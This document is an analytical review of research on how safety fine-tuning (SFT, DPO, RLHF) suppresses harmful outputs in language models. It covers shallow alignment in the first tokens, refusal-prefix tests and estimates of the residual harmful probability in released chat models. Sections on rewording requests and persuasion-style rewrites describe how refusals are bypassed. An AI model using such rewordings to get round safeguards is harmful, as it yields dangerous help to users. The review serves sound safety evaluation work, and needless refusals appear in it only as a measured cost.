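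*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the final-layer activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO. The activations shifted in nearly the same direction for every prompt, with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s, and subtracting the average shift nearly restored the original behaviour. The researchers conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes, but their experiment doesn't measure belief, and their derivation compares two single tokens rather than whole answers. A uniform shift also explains refusals poorly, because it would raise the score of "Sorry" about as much for a cake recipe as for a bomb recipe, and a useful model has to treat those requests differently.

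The bypass account was still current in late 2026, when *Many Biases, One Circuit* cited Lee and colleagues' result alongside newer evidence that SFT and DPO largely reuse mechanisms already present in the starting model. The paper also cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes internal activity more consistently than DPO does, so results on DPO may not carry over to RLHF.

### Attempts to remove the components

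If DPO leaves toxic components in place, a developer could try to edit them directly. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) compare a model's internal activity on matched toxic and non-toxic sentences to find the main directions in which the two differ. They then delete those directions from the weights through which MLP blocks write to the residual stream, so the blocks can no longer write along them, whatever the prompt. Uppaal and colleagues nevertheless argue that the edit resembles one step of DPO with the noise removed, which suggests that DPO's first steps change the weights in partly the same direction as the edit.

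*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared fine-tuning (SFT and DPO) with directly editing the weights of Mistral-7B, using harmful questions and jailbreak prompts. SFT and DPO hardly changed the probe's toxicity score for the weights of the layer it had identified as toxic, but they changed the activity entering that layer. The direct edit left that activity unchanged but lowered the weights' toxicity by 2.72%. The edited model resisted 97.1% of the test attacks, compared with 93.7% for DPO.

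A 2.72% reduction is far from removal. The edit also trained the model to give a safe answer, and the model then sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. The edit may therefore have taught the model a new tendency to refuse as much as it erased anything. The paper describes its account of all three methods as hypothetical.

### From swear words to dangerous instructions

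The internal evidence suggests that DPO, at least when applied to toxic language, does not remove the underlying components. It does not show whether DPO reweights responses or only suppresses some of them, because both would leave those components usable. Lee and colleagues changed the vectors by hand, so the evidence also does not show how easily harmful output returns after further training.

Toxic language is unusually easy to trace because a swear word is often a single token, and a single value vector can promote it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* describes an edit guided only by the difference between the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". This edit reduced toxicity about as well as one based on the trained probe.

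Instructions for making a weapon can consist entirely of polite, ordinary words, so a toxicity detector might give them a low score. Their harm comes from the facts they contain and the way hundreds of tokens fit together. GPT2-medium probably has little dangerous knowledge to suppress, and the experiment didn't test for any. The fall in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 therefore doesn't show how much less likely a model becomes to give working instructions, or whether it retains the knowledge needed to write them.

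## Llama 2 Chat and Gemma: a drop concentrated in the first words

Lee and colleagues' experiment used GPT2-medium, which continues text and cannot refuse a request, so it doesn't show what training changes in a model that can refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two base models with their chat versions on 330 harmful instructions. The chat versions gave almost no harmful answers. But when given the same harmful answer, each chat version's predictions differed from its base model's mostly over the first few tokens.

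### Harmful answers before and after tuning

The models were Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Their chat versions had gone through SFT and RLHF, so the comparison covers all training after pretraining and cannot isolate the preference stage. The instructions came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark with 11 categories of harmful use. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

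Qi and colleagues also made each model begin its answer with a fixed refusal phrase and then continue freely. The table gives the share of harmful answers for three of the five phrases they tried.

| Model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
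| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Starting the base Gemma model's answers with five set words made it look about as safe as full safety training did. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so a developer could make them look safe by changing only how their answers begin. Llama's chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a later Gemma chat model opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

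The 0% for Llama does not rule out harmful answers, because Qi and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.6, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 60% of the probability at each step. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.7, sampling always picks that word, and the remaining 0.3 goes unmeasured. Repeated sampling under other settings can find harmful answers that such a test misses. The same Llama model scored 1.5% in another of the paper's experiments.

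### Per-token KL on fixed harmful answers

The fixed openings show that changing the first words would be enough, but not that training took this route. To test that, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed each answer to the base and chat models one token at a time and compared the two predictions at every position. For position k of a harmful answer h, the comparison is:

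KL(k) = sum over tokens v of π_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) × log [π_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) / π_base(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁)]

In both model families, this divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues plot the curves but do not tabulate the values. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found about 1.8 nats at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones.

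Per-token KL measures how far apart two whole predictions are, not how far the probability of the next harmful token fell. Suppose the base model gives "Step" and "I" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word. If training lowers "Step" to 0.001, its log-probability falls by 6.2 nats and the KL is 0.69 nats. If training instead lowers it to one in a million, the fall is 13.1 nats, but the KL is still 0.69. The formula weights each token by its probability under the chat model, so a token with almost no probability under that model adds little to the KL, however far it fell.

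The curve would also slope down somewhat for harmless text. The more of an answer two models have read, the less freedom either has in choosing the next word, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same fading on ordinary requests. Bach and colleagues give a rough comparison. They counted tokens that a base model rated higher than a chat model did, in harmful and in harmless contexts. The count fell from 45 over the first three positions to 35 after position 15 in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. (The two models came from slightly different Llama releases, which could account for some of the differences.)

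Qi and colleagues describe the pattern as a KL "budget" spent mostly on the first few tokens. Those tokens do have the highest KL per token, but the later ones could still contribute more in total. If a KL of 0.5 persisted through a 300-token answer, the last 295 tokens would add up to about 148 nats, while the first five, at 1.8 each, would add up to only 9. The RLHF penalty also uses a different quantity, the average KL over answers that the trained model writes itself. A chat model that always refuses incurs no penalty for changing its predictions in the middle of a harmful answer, so something other than the penalty must have kept its predictions for later tokens close to the base model's.

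### Splitting a drop by position

The chain rule gives a more direct measure, because the change in a harmful answer's log-likelihood is the sum of the changes at each position:

Δ(h) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ, where Δₜ = log π(hₜ | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(hₜ | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

Take an invented harmful answer of 300 tokens that loses 25 nats in training, 20 of them in the first five tokens.

| Part of the answer | Fall | Fall per token | Probability of the part divided by |
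|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens | 20 nats | 4.0 nats | 485 million |
| Other 295 tokens | 5 nats | 0.017 nats | 148 |
| Whole answer | 25 nats | 0.083 nats | 72 billion |

The factor of 148 comes from making each of 295 tokens only about 1.7% less likely, and a reader could not tell the two models' continuations apart. The training therefore does much less to stop a harmful response that has already begun than to prevent one from starting. The per-token average of 0.083 nats, the kind of figure that Yan and colleagues report for Baichuan2, matches neither the large drop in the first words nor the small drop in the rest.

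A concentrated drop also has the advantage of extending to harmful answers that never appeared in training, since any harmful answer that starts with the same five tokens loses the same 20 nats. If the model has only a few common ways to begin a harmful answer, and training makes all of them less likely, the total probability of harmful answers falls steeply.

Spreading the 25-nat drop evenly across the response would do less to prevent harmful output when the model writes from the first word. The opening would lose only 0.4 nats, keeping two-thirds of its probability, and each later token would become 8% less likely. The exact rejected response would be as unlikely as in the table, but the model could easily begin the same way and then paraphrase the rest.

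Menezes and colleagues argue that DPO left the openings of Manacá's answers unchanged. If so, Manacá and Llama 2 Chat are opposite cases, and only Llama 2 Chat, whose openings changed, refuses.

### Why RLHF rarely reaches the later tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the answers used in each kind of training. In SFT, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half a set of dangerous instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model has just written. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes harmful text that the reward could penalize later in the answer.

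Like the reward, the KL penalty depends on sampled answers, so neither has much effect on what the model writes after a harmful opening, except through parameters the model also uses for other text.

This is evidence against reweighting only under a further condition. The formula for the RLHF optimum applies to continuations as well as to whole answers. After any given beginning, it multiplies the reference probability of each ending by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the reference model would switch to a refusal once in 10,000 times. With rewards of 1 for switching and −1 for continuing, and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of switching by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The model should then switch almost every time, and the log-probability of the rest of the harmful text should fall by about 11 nats.

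If the reference model would turn back only once in 10 billion times, the same formula implies a loss of 0.05 nats. In that case, even perfect reweighting could produce only a shallow drop. Base models probably turn back very rarely, since such text is unnatural, and a reward model might not give the highest reward to an answer that starts harmfully and then stops. Deciding between the two accounts would require measuring how often the reference model turns back, alongside the KL curves.

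### Do later tokens receive too little gradient?

The sampling explanation does not cover DPO, which trains on complete harmful answers whether or not the model would write them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both SFT and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Their explanation starts from the factor 1 − p in the gradient on a token's score, which makes it hard to raise or lower the probability of tokens the model already predicts with confidence.

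The argument then runs in four steps:

1. Once an answer has taken a direction, a base model predicts the rest confidently. In the idealized version, which they call autoregressive consistency, there is a position after which the model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε, for any ε however small.
2. The gradient at those later positions is then at most proportional to √ε.
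3. The first update therefore changes mainly the early tokens and leaves the later predictions nearly as confident as before.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next update, so after K updates the later predictions are still close to those of the base model.

The fourth step requires a small learning rate η:

η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (α × K × G)

Here ε₂ is the change allowed at later positions, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and α depends on how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters. Doubling the number of updates halves the permitted learning rate. The theorem therefore limits the total distance training can move the parameters, and gives little information about a long run at an ordinary learning rate.

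The first step is also only roughly true. Lyu and colleagues measured it on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text. But a token with a probability of 0.5 still responds half as strongly as a very improbable one, and there are far more later tokens than early ones. An average of 0.5 can include many tokens near 1, so the mechanism may still be real, but it seems too weak to explain the whole pattern.

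Bach and colleagues propose a related cause. They suggest that the parameters behind the first tokens receive gradient from every later prediction that depends on them, while the last tokens contribute only to their own predictions. This would apply to fine-tuning on any subject, so it fits the fading on ordinary requests but does not explain anything specific to safety.

### DPO on complete harmful answers

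Kumar and colleagues found that the likelihood of later tokens fell a great deal under DPO, though it should barely have fallen if those tokens received almost no gradient. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safeguards had been removed, and ran five epochs of DPO at β = 0.1 on their filtered safe-over-unsafe pairs. They then computed the fall at each position (−Δₜ in the formula above) for 200 unsafe rejected answers from held-out pairs.

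The drop extended well past the first words, averaging 3.3 nats per token between positions 20 and 100, which makes each token about 27 times less likely. The total over those 81 positions is roughly 267 nats. Training on whole harmful answers probably explains much of the difference from Llama 2 Chat, because every later token of a rejected response enters the DPO loss.

Yet these models were less safe than Llama 2 Chat. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, DPO lowered the share of harmful answers from 84.9% to 23.5%. The judges and most of the prompts differed from those of Qi and colleagues, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the later tokens in fixed harmful texts by hundreds of nats, but the models still wrote other harmful texts.

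There is no matching curve for harmless answers either. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO can lower the log-likelihood of unrelated sentences by more than 100 nats, so some of the 267 nats may have nothing to do with harm.

Kumar and colleagues then changed the training schedule. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, split them into three stages, and gradually added harder pairs within each stage. At the start of each new stage, they replaced the reference model with the current model. The average drop at positions 20 to 100 grew to 9.0 nats per token, and the share of harmful answers fell to 9.9%.

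Replacing the reference model partly explains the bigger fall. It resets every margin to zero, which restores DPO's weight on each pair to its starting value, and the penalty no longer keeps the model close to where it began. But a version with new reference models and random order within each stage still gave 19% harmful answers, while one with the gradual schedule and a fixed reference model gave 14%. The order of the pairs therefore seems to have mattered more for safety than replacing the reference model did. Kumar and colleagues plotted the fall by position only for plain DPO and the full method, so it is unclear whether order also mattered more for the depth of the fall.

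### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the change beyond the first words by adding examples that ordinary training lacks. Each of their 256 "safety recovery examples" combines a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to give the refusal after reading the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k is zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful part.

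They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs. To keep the model useful, they filled four-fifths of each batch with harmless instructions paired with the model's own original answers. Afterwards, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. The model also became more resistant to several kinds of misuse. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

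This training specifies which tokens gain probability, unlike a loss that only pushes harmful tokens down. At each position it covers, raising the probability of a refusal's first word takes probability from the other tokens, including the next harmful one. Meta's training pipeline is not public, so the method started from a finished chat model, and the results do not show what would happen if a developer included such examples from the beginning. Extending the change deeper into the response also did not make the model immune to harmful fine-tuning, which can quickly reverse the change in the first tokens.

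Bach and colleagues got a deeper change without any training. As the chat model wrote, they lowered the score of each token that the base model preferred, in proportion to the difference between the two models' scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, the KL from the base model rose from 1.8 to 10.0 at early positions and from 0.5 to 6.0 at later ones. A rule that pushes the model away from the base model at every token raises the KL almost automatically, so the size of the KL is weak evidence of better safety. General ability hardly suffered, with the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling from 68.0 to 66.8. They later trained a similar penalty into the model's weights because running two models at once takes a lot of compute.

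### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so their first tokens are not the first tokens of the answer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked where a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, would need correcting. They sampled 500 responses to harmful prompts and compared the model's predictions along each response with those of a "teacher", the same model with an added instruction to refuse.

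The gap between the model's predictions and the teacher's spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30. It was especially large at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". The teacher was the same model, with identical weights, explicitly instructed to refuse, so training cannot have caused this pattern. The instruction changes the model's predictions mainly at the start of a response. Once the model has read enough of a compliant response, it predicts much the same continuation with or without the instruction. Some concentration at the beginning therefore seems to be a property of how these models continue text.

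Fu and colleagues built a training method on this. The model writes its own responses, and at every token the loss pulls its prediction towards the teacher's. Most of the training signal then comes from near the start of the response, where the two predictions disagree. They compared the method with SFT on safe responses that the model had written earlier under a similar instruction.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful responses | Needless refusals |
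|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| SFT on its own safe responses | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| Token-by-token training towards the teacher | 15.4% | 6.4% |

SFT also left a larger gap from the teacher throughout the response, including the first tokens. The other method's advantage over SFT on harmful responses did not hold at every model size. In Qwen3-8B, both methods reduced harmful responses to below 2%, and SFT did slightly better.

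Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, aimed for the opposite pattern. They used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognizing a harmful request in the reasoning, keeping the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering something useful. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high through the whole response on safety data and stayed low on general data. On StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe responses rose from 52.1% to 99.0%.

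The sustained KL that Sun and colleagues interpret as deep alignment is at least partly a change of format, because the model first learned a set routine of assessing the request, naming the harmful intent, refusing and suggesting an alternative. A new routine changes predictions throughout a response, whether or not the model has become less likely to continue a harmful text. The low KL on general data rules out a change of style that affects every request equally. To show that harmful text itself became less likely at each depth, Sun and colleagues would need to measure the drop in likelihood along fixed harmful answers, as Kumar and colleagues did.

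*ShallowDefend* (2026), which deals with multi-turn conversations, accepts a concentrated change but moves it to a better place. The model first writes a short assessment of the request, then an explicit decision that governs its reply. The per-token KL pattern differs from that of ordinary safety training, and the researchers conclude that the safety-relevant change now lies in the assessment and decision instead of a stock refusal phrase.

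## Five released chat models: the harmful probability that remains

The per-token measurements on Llama 2 Chat and Gemma covered only harmful texts that researchers had chosen in advance, so they cannot show the total probability of a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimated that total for five released chat models by sampling many responses. Even without a jailbreak, each model eventually gave harmful answers to many requests it had seemed to handle safely.

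### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues first generated one answer to each of the 313 requests in StrongReject by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. The middle column comes from a smaller test in the same paper, on 100 of the requests.

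| Model | Greedy answer | 100 sampled answers | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | Not reported | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from one request to 56. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers sampled. Qwen2.5-7B looks worse than Llama-3.1-8B at 100 answers but better at 10,000.

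These are shares of requests, not probabilities of a harmful answer. If a request has total harmful probability Q, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k draws is 1 − (1 − Q)ᵏ. With 10,000 draws, that chance is 63% when Q is 1 in 10,000 and 10% when Q is 1 in 100,000. The last column is therefore roughly the share of requests with a Q above 1 in 10,000, and the middle column is roughly the share with a Q above 1 in 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, about a tenth of requests have a Q above 1 in 100, and about three-quarters have a Q above 1 in 10,000.

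The shares also give lower and upper bounds on the average of Q over all requests, because 1 − (1 − Q)ᵏ is at least Q and at most k × Q. For Llama-3.1-8B, the middle column puts the average between 0.11% and 11%, ignoring the sampling error from using only 100 requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the 10,000-answer figure puts it between 0.002% and 17.9%. A request with no harmful answer in 10,000 could still have a Q of up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

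Such counts are sensitive to judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would produce a hit on 63% of requests even if the model always refused. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated 50 harmful requests 100 times each, and manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. A keyword check gave 100%, because it counted any answer that lacked a listed refusal phrase. The paper suggests that alignment may provide "probabilistic suppression" instead of reliably excluding the behaviour. But reweighting would also leave some harmful probability, because multiplying a positive probability by exp(r/β) never makes it zero, so finding that some remains doesn't distinguish suppression from reweighting.

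### Importance sampling

Direct sampling needs about 1/Q answers to produce a single hit. Importance sampling draws the answers from a second model, q, which is more prone to harmful output, and then corrects for the difference. Let h(y) be 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. For the model under test, π, the total harmful probability is:

Q(x) = average of h(y) over answers drawn from π

= average of h(y) × π(y | x)/q(y | x) over answers drawn from q

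With k answers y₁ to yₖ drawn from q, the estimate is:

(1/k) × sum over i of h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ | x)/q(yᵢ | x)

Suppose π answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and q does so half the time, with every harmful answer exactly 5,000 times as likely under q. A sample of 500 answers from q would contain about 250 harmful ones. Each gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5% of that value, and direct sampling would need around 5 million answers to match it.

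Actual savings are much smaller because the ratio π/q varies from answer to answer. Small per-token differences between π and q multiply over a long answer, so a few answers with large ratios can dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 importance samples with the results of 10,000 direct samples, and the two nearly agreed for most requests. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples with importance sampling. They could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 importance samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. But the comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it gives little evidence of accuracy much below 1 in 10,000. Direct estimates of low probabilities are also noisy. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are consistent with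 any probability from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The method can also fail without any obvious sign. If q rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that π does produce, most runs will include no answers of that kind and give an estimate that is too low.

### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, without asking it to get around a model's safeguards. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four requests, which concerned biological risks. The table shows two of the requests, with the rewording that had the highest estimate for each model.

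| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | 12.2 nats |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 | 14.6 nats |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 7.7 nats |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 19.5 nats |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000014 | 0.0014 | 9.2 nats |
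| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | Undefined |

The smallest values are the least trustworthy. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is far below any value checked by direct sampling, and a chat model's harmful probability is almost certainly not exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which discusses this problem for a related task, points out that common error measures break down when an estimate is zero, and that an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate only raises a false alarm.

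The high values are easier to confirm, and direct samples of 200 answers matched them. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the worst rewording of each of 100 requests, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Picking the highest of 25 rewordings exaggerates how much an ordinary change of wording matters. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a card charge to trick a shop into a refund. In the reworded version, the user no longer mentions a trick and asks how to proceed legally, which a model could reasonably help with. Still, small shifts in meaning are unlikely to explain a factor of a million.

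For the wordings with high estimates, training can have lowered the harmful probability only so far. A probability cannot start above 1, so if Llama-3.1-8B now answers the reworded xenophobia request harmfully 28% of the time, its total harmful probability for that wording has fallen by at most 1.3 nats. For the original wording, a fall from 0.5 to 0.00000013 would be 15 nats.

Reweighting could produce such a difference, but only under unlikely conditions. If all refusals get one reward and all harmful answers another under both wordings, the optimum changes the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount for each wording. The reference model must then already have had the gap of about 15 nats in log-odds, answering harmfully, for example, 99.9% of the time under one wording and 0.03% under the other. Otherwise, the reward model must have scored the answers very differently depending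 on the wording. It seems more likely that training taught the models to refuse some phrasings far better than others. Nobody measured these requests before and after each stage, so the unevenness could have arisen during SFT.

Wording also affects how often newer models fulfill harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) rewrote SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and took one answer to each. Under the most effective style for each model, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 17.0% to 26.1% for GPT-5.5, from 23.2% to 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.1% to 91.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Several styles use persuasion, so this test is closer to an attack than Grok-3's plain rewordings were.

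Because requests differ so much, Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst case among requests a model has not yet received. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a harmful probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of tested requests exceed 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will too. Angell and colleagues fitted F on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and tested it on the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets, so unfamiliar requests would be a harder test.

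### Estimates without a second model

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the need for a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physics simulations. It works as follows:

1. The original model starts many answers in parallel, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. At set points, the software groups the partial answers by signs of how likely they are to turn harmful.
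3. It copies answers in thinly populated groups and drops some in crowded ones, without changing each group's total weight. If it turns one partial answer into four copies, each copy carries a quarter of the weight.
4. When the answers are finished, the weights of the harmful ones add up to the estimate.

The estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups. Poor grouping only makes it noisier.

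Liu and colleagues report harmful probabilities for individual StrongReject requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The second and third columns below show means of five runs with 1,024 answers each. The last column gives the largest possible fall in the total harmful probability, calculated from the direct estimate and a starting probability of 1.

| Type of request | 10,000 direct answers | Weighted ensemble | Importance sampling | Largest possible fall |
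|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% | 3.7 nats |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% | 3.3 nats |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 6.0 nats |

For these three requests, the total harmful probability cannot have fallen by more than about 6 nats over all of training. By comparison, fixed harmful answers lost roughly 267 nats in Kumar and colleagues' DPO runs on other models, though other harmful texts remained likely there too.

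The weighted ensemble came closest to the direct figure each time, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. Importance sampling is supposed to produce more harmful answers than direct sampling. Only 2.34% of its answers to the disinformation request were harmful, slightly below the direct rate, so Liu and colleagues may not have set up their version well. Harmful answers with probabilities of a few percent are also too common for either method to show much benefit over direct sampling. Five direct runs of 1,024 answers would typically have missed by about 9%, 7% and 28% on the three requests, and the weighted ensemble missed by 14%, 16% and 26%.

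Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model. Loosening the toxicity threshold raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Reusing the old samples, the best weighted ensembles still estimated about 29 in 100,000, while importance sampling gave 12. The second model used for importance sampling had learned to generate stories that met the old definition and seldom generated the newly included ones.

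### Rarer events

Other methods aim to estimate much smaller probabilities, but they were not tested on harmful answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectory sampling, which cuts a finished text at some point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring unusual texts. Combining runs that favour unusual texts to different degrees makes it possible to recover probabilities under the original model. The paper applies this method to an 8-million-parameter story model to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read.

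Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that trajectory sampling produced no hits on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Their method, a form of importance sampling, needs no initial examples of the event. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could check, such as particular tokens appearing in the output. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, its estimates were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

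That precision would be enough to tell a harmful probability of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. The method may not work as well for harmful answers, which take many forms and which only a judge can recognize. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead splits a small probability into a product of larger ones, so that 1 in a million might become six steps of 1 in 10.

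### Olmo 3 before and after each stage

The sampling studies measured only finished chat models, so they show how much harmful probability remains but not how much training removed. Latif and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison by testing the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which has an Instruct version and a Think version that reasons before answering. They took one greedy answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The table gives the share of final answers that an automated judge labeled unsafe.

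| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

In the Instruct version, the whole reduction came from SFT, which cut unsafe answers by a factor of 13 on one benchmark and 7 on the other. DPO then raised the unsafe share in all four comparisons. The smallest rise, from 3.0% to 5.3%, could be partly noise, because a second run of the same SFT checkpoint gave 3.9%. The rise on AILuminate, from about 58 unsafe answers to 107, is too large to explain this way. According to SORRY-Bench's own judge, the Instruct model also fulfilled more requests after DPO, 24.9% compared with 14.2% before.

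Olmo 3's preference pairs may explain the rise, since they contrasted a large model's answers with a very small model's and so mainly taught quality. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO improved the Think model's general scores, while further SFT on the same chosen answers lowered all of those scores. More capable answers to harmful requests are also more likely to count as real assistance. These results are therefore weak evidence about DPO on safety pairs, but they show that a preference stage can increase harmful output in a released model.

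The base model's figure is less comparable with the others because Latif and colleagues gave it requests as raw text but used a chat format for the later stages. The unsafe share can also change a great deal without SFT or DPO. In versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the unsafe share on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on what the training rewarded.

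Greedy answers may still give a fair estimate of the average harmful probability. When Latif and colleagues sampled one answer per request from the Instruct SFT checkpoint at temperature 1.0, excluding the least likely tokens, 3.4% of answers were unsafe on SORRY-Bench and 6.0% on AILuminate. Greedy decoding in the same series of tests gave 3.9% and 5.4%. Most of the average probably comes from a minority of requests that the model usually answers harmfully. Requests with a harmful probability of 1 in 10,000 add almost nothing to it, so a training stage could lower the average without making those rare failures less likely.

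An experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows how reinforcement learning can leave some probability of bad outputs. The researchers limited a model's outputs to two tokens so they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but barely at all later, because the model had almost stopped producing bad outputs that training could penalize. A method that deliberately sampled bad outputs reduced the probability much further, with nearly the same average reward.

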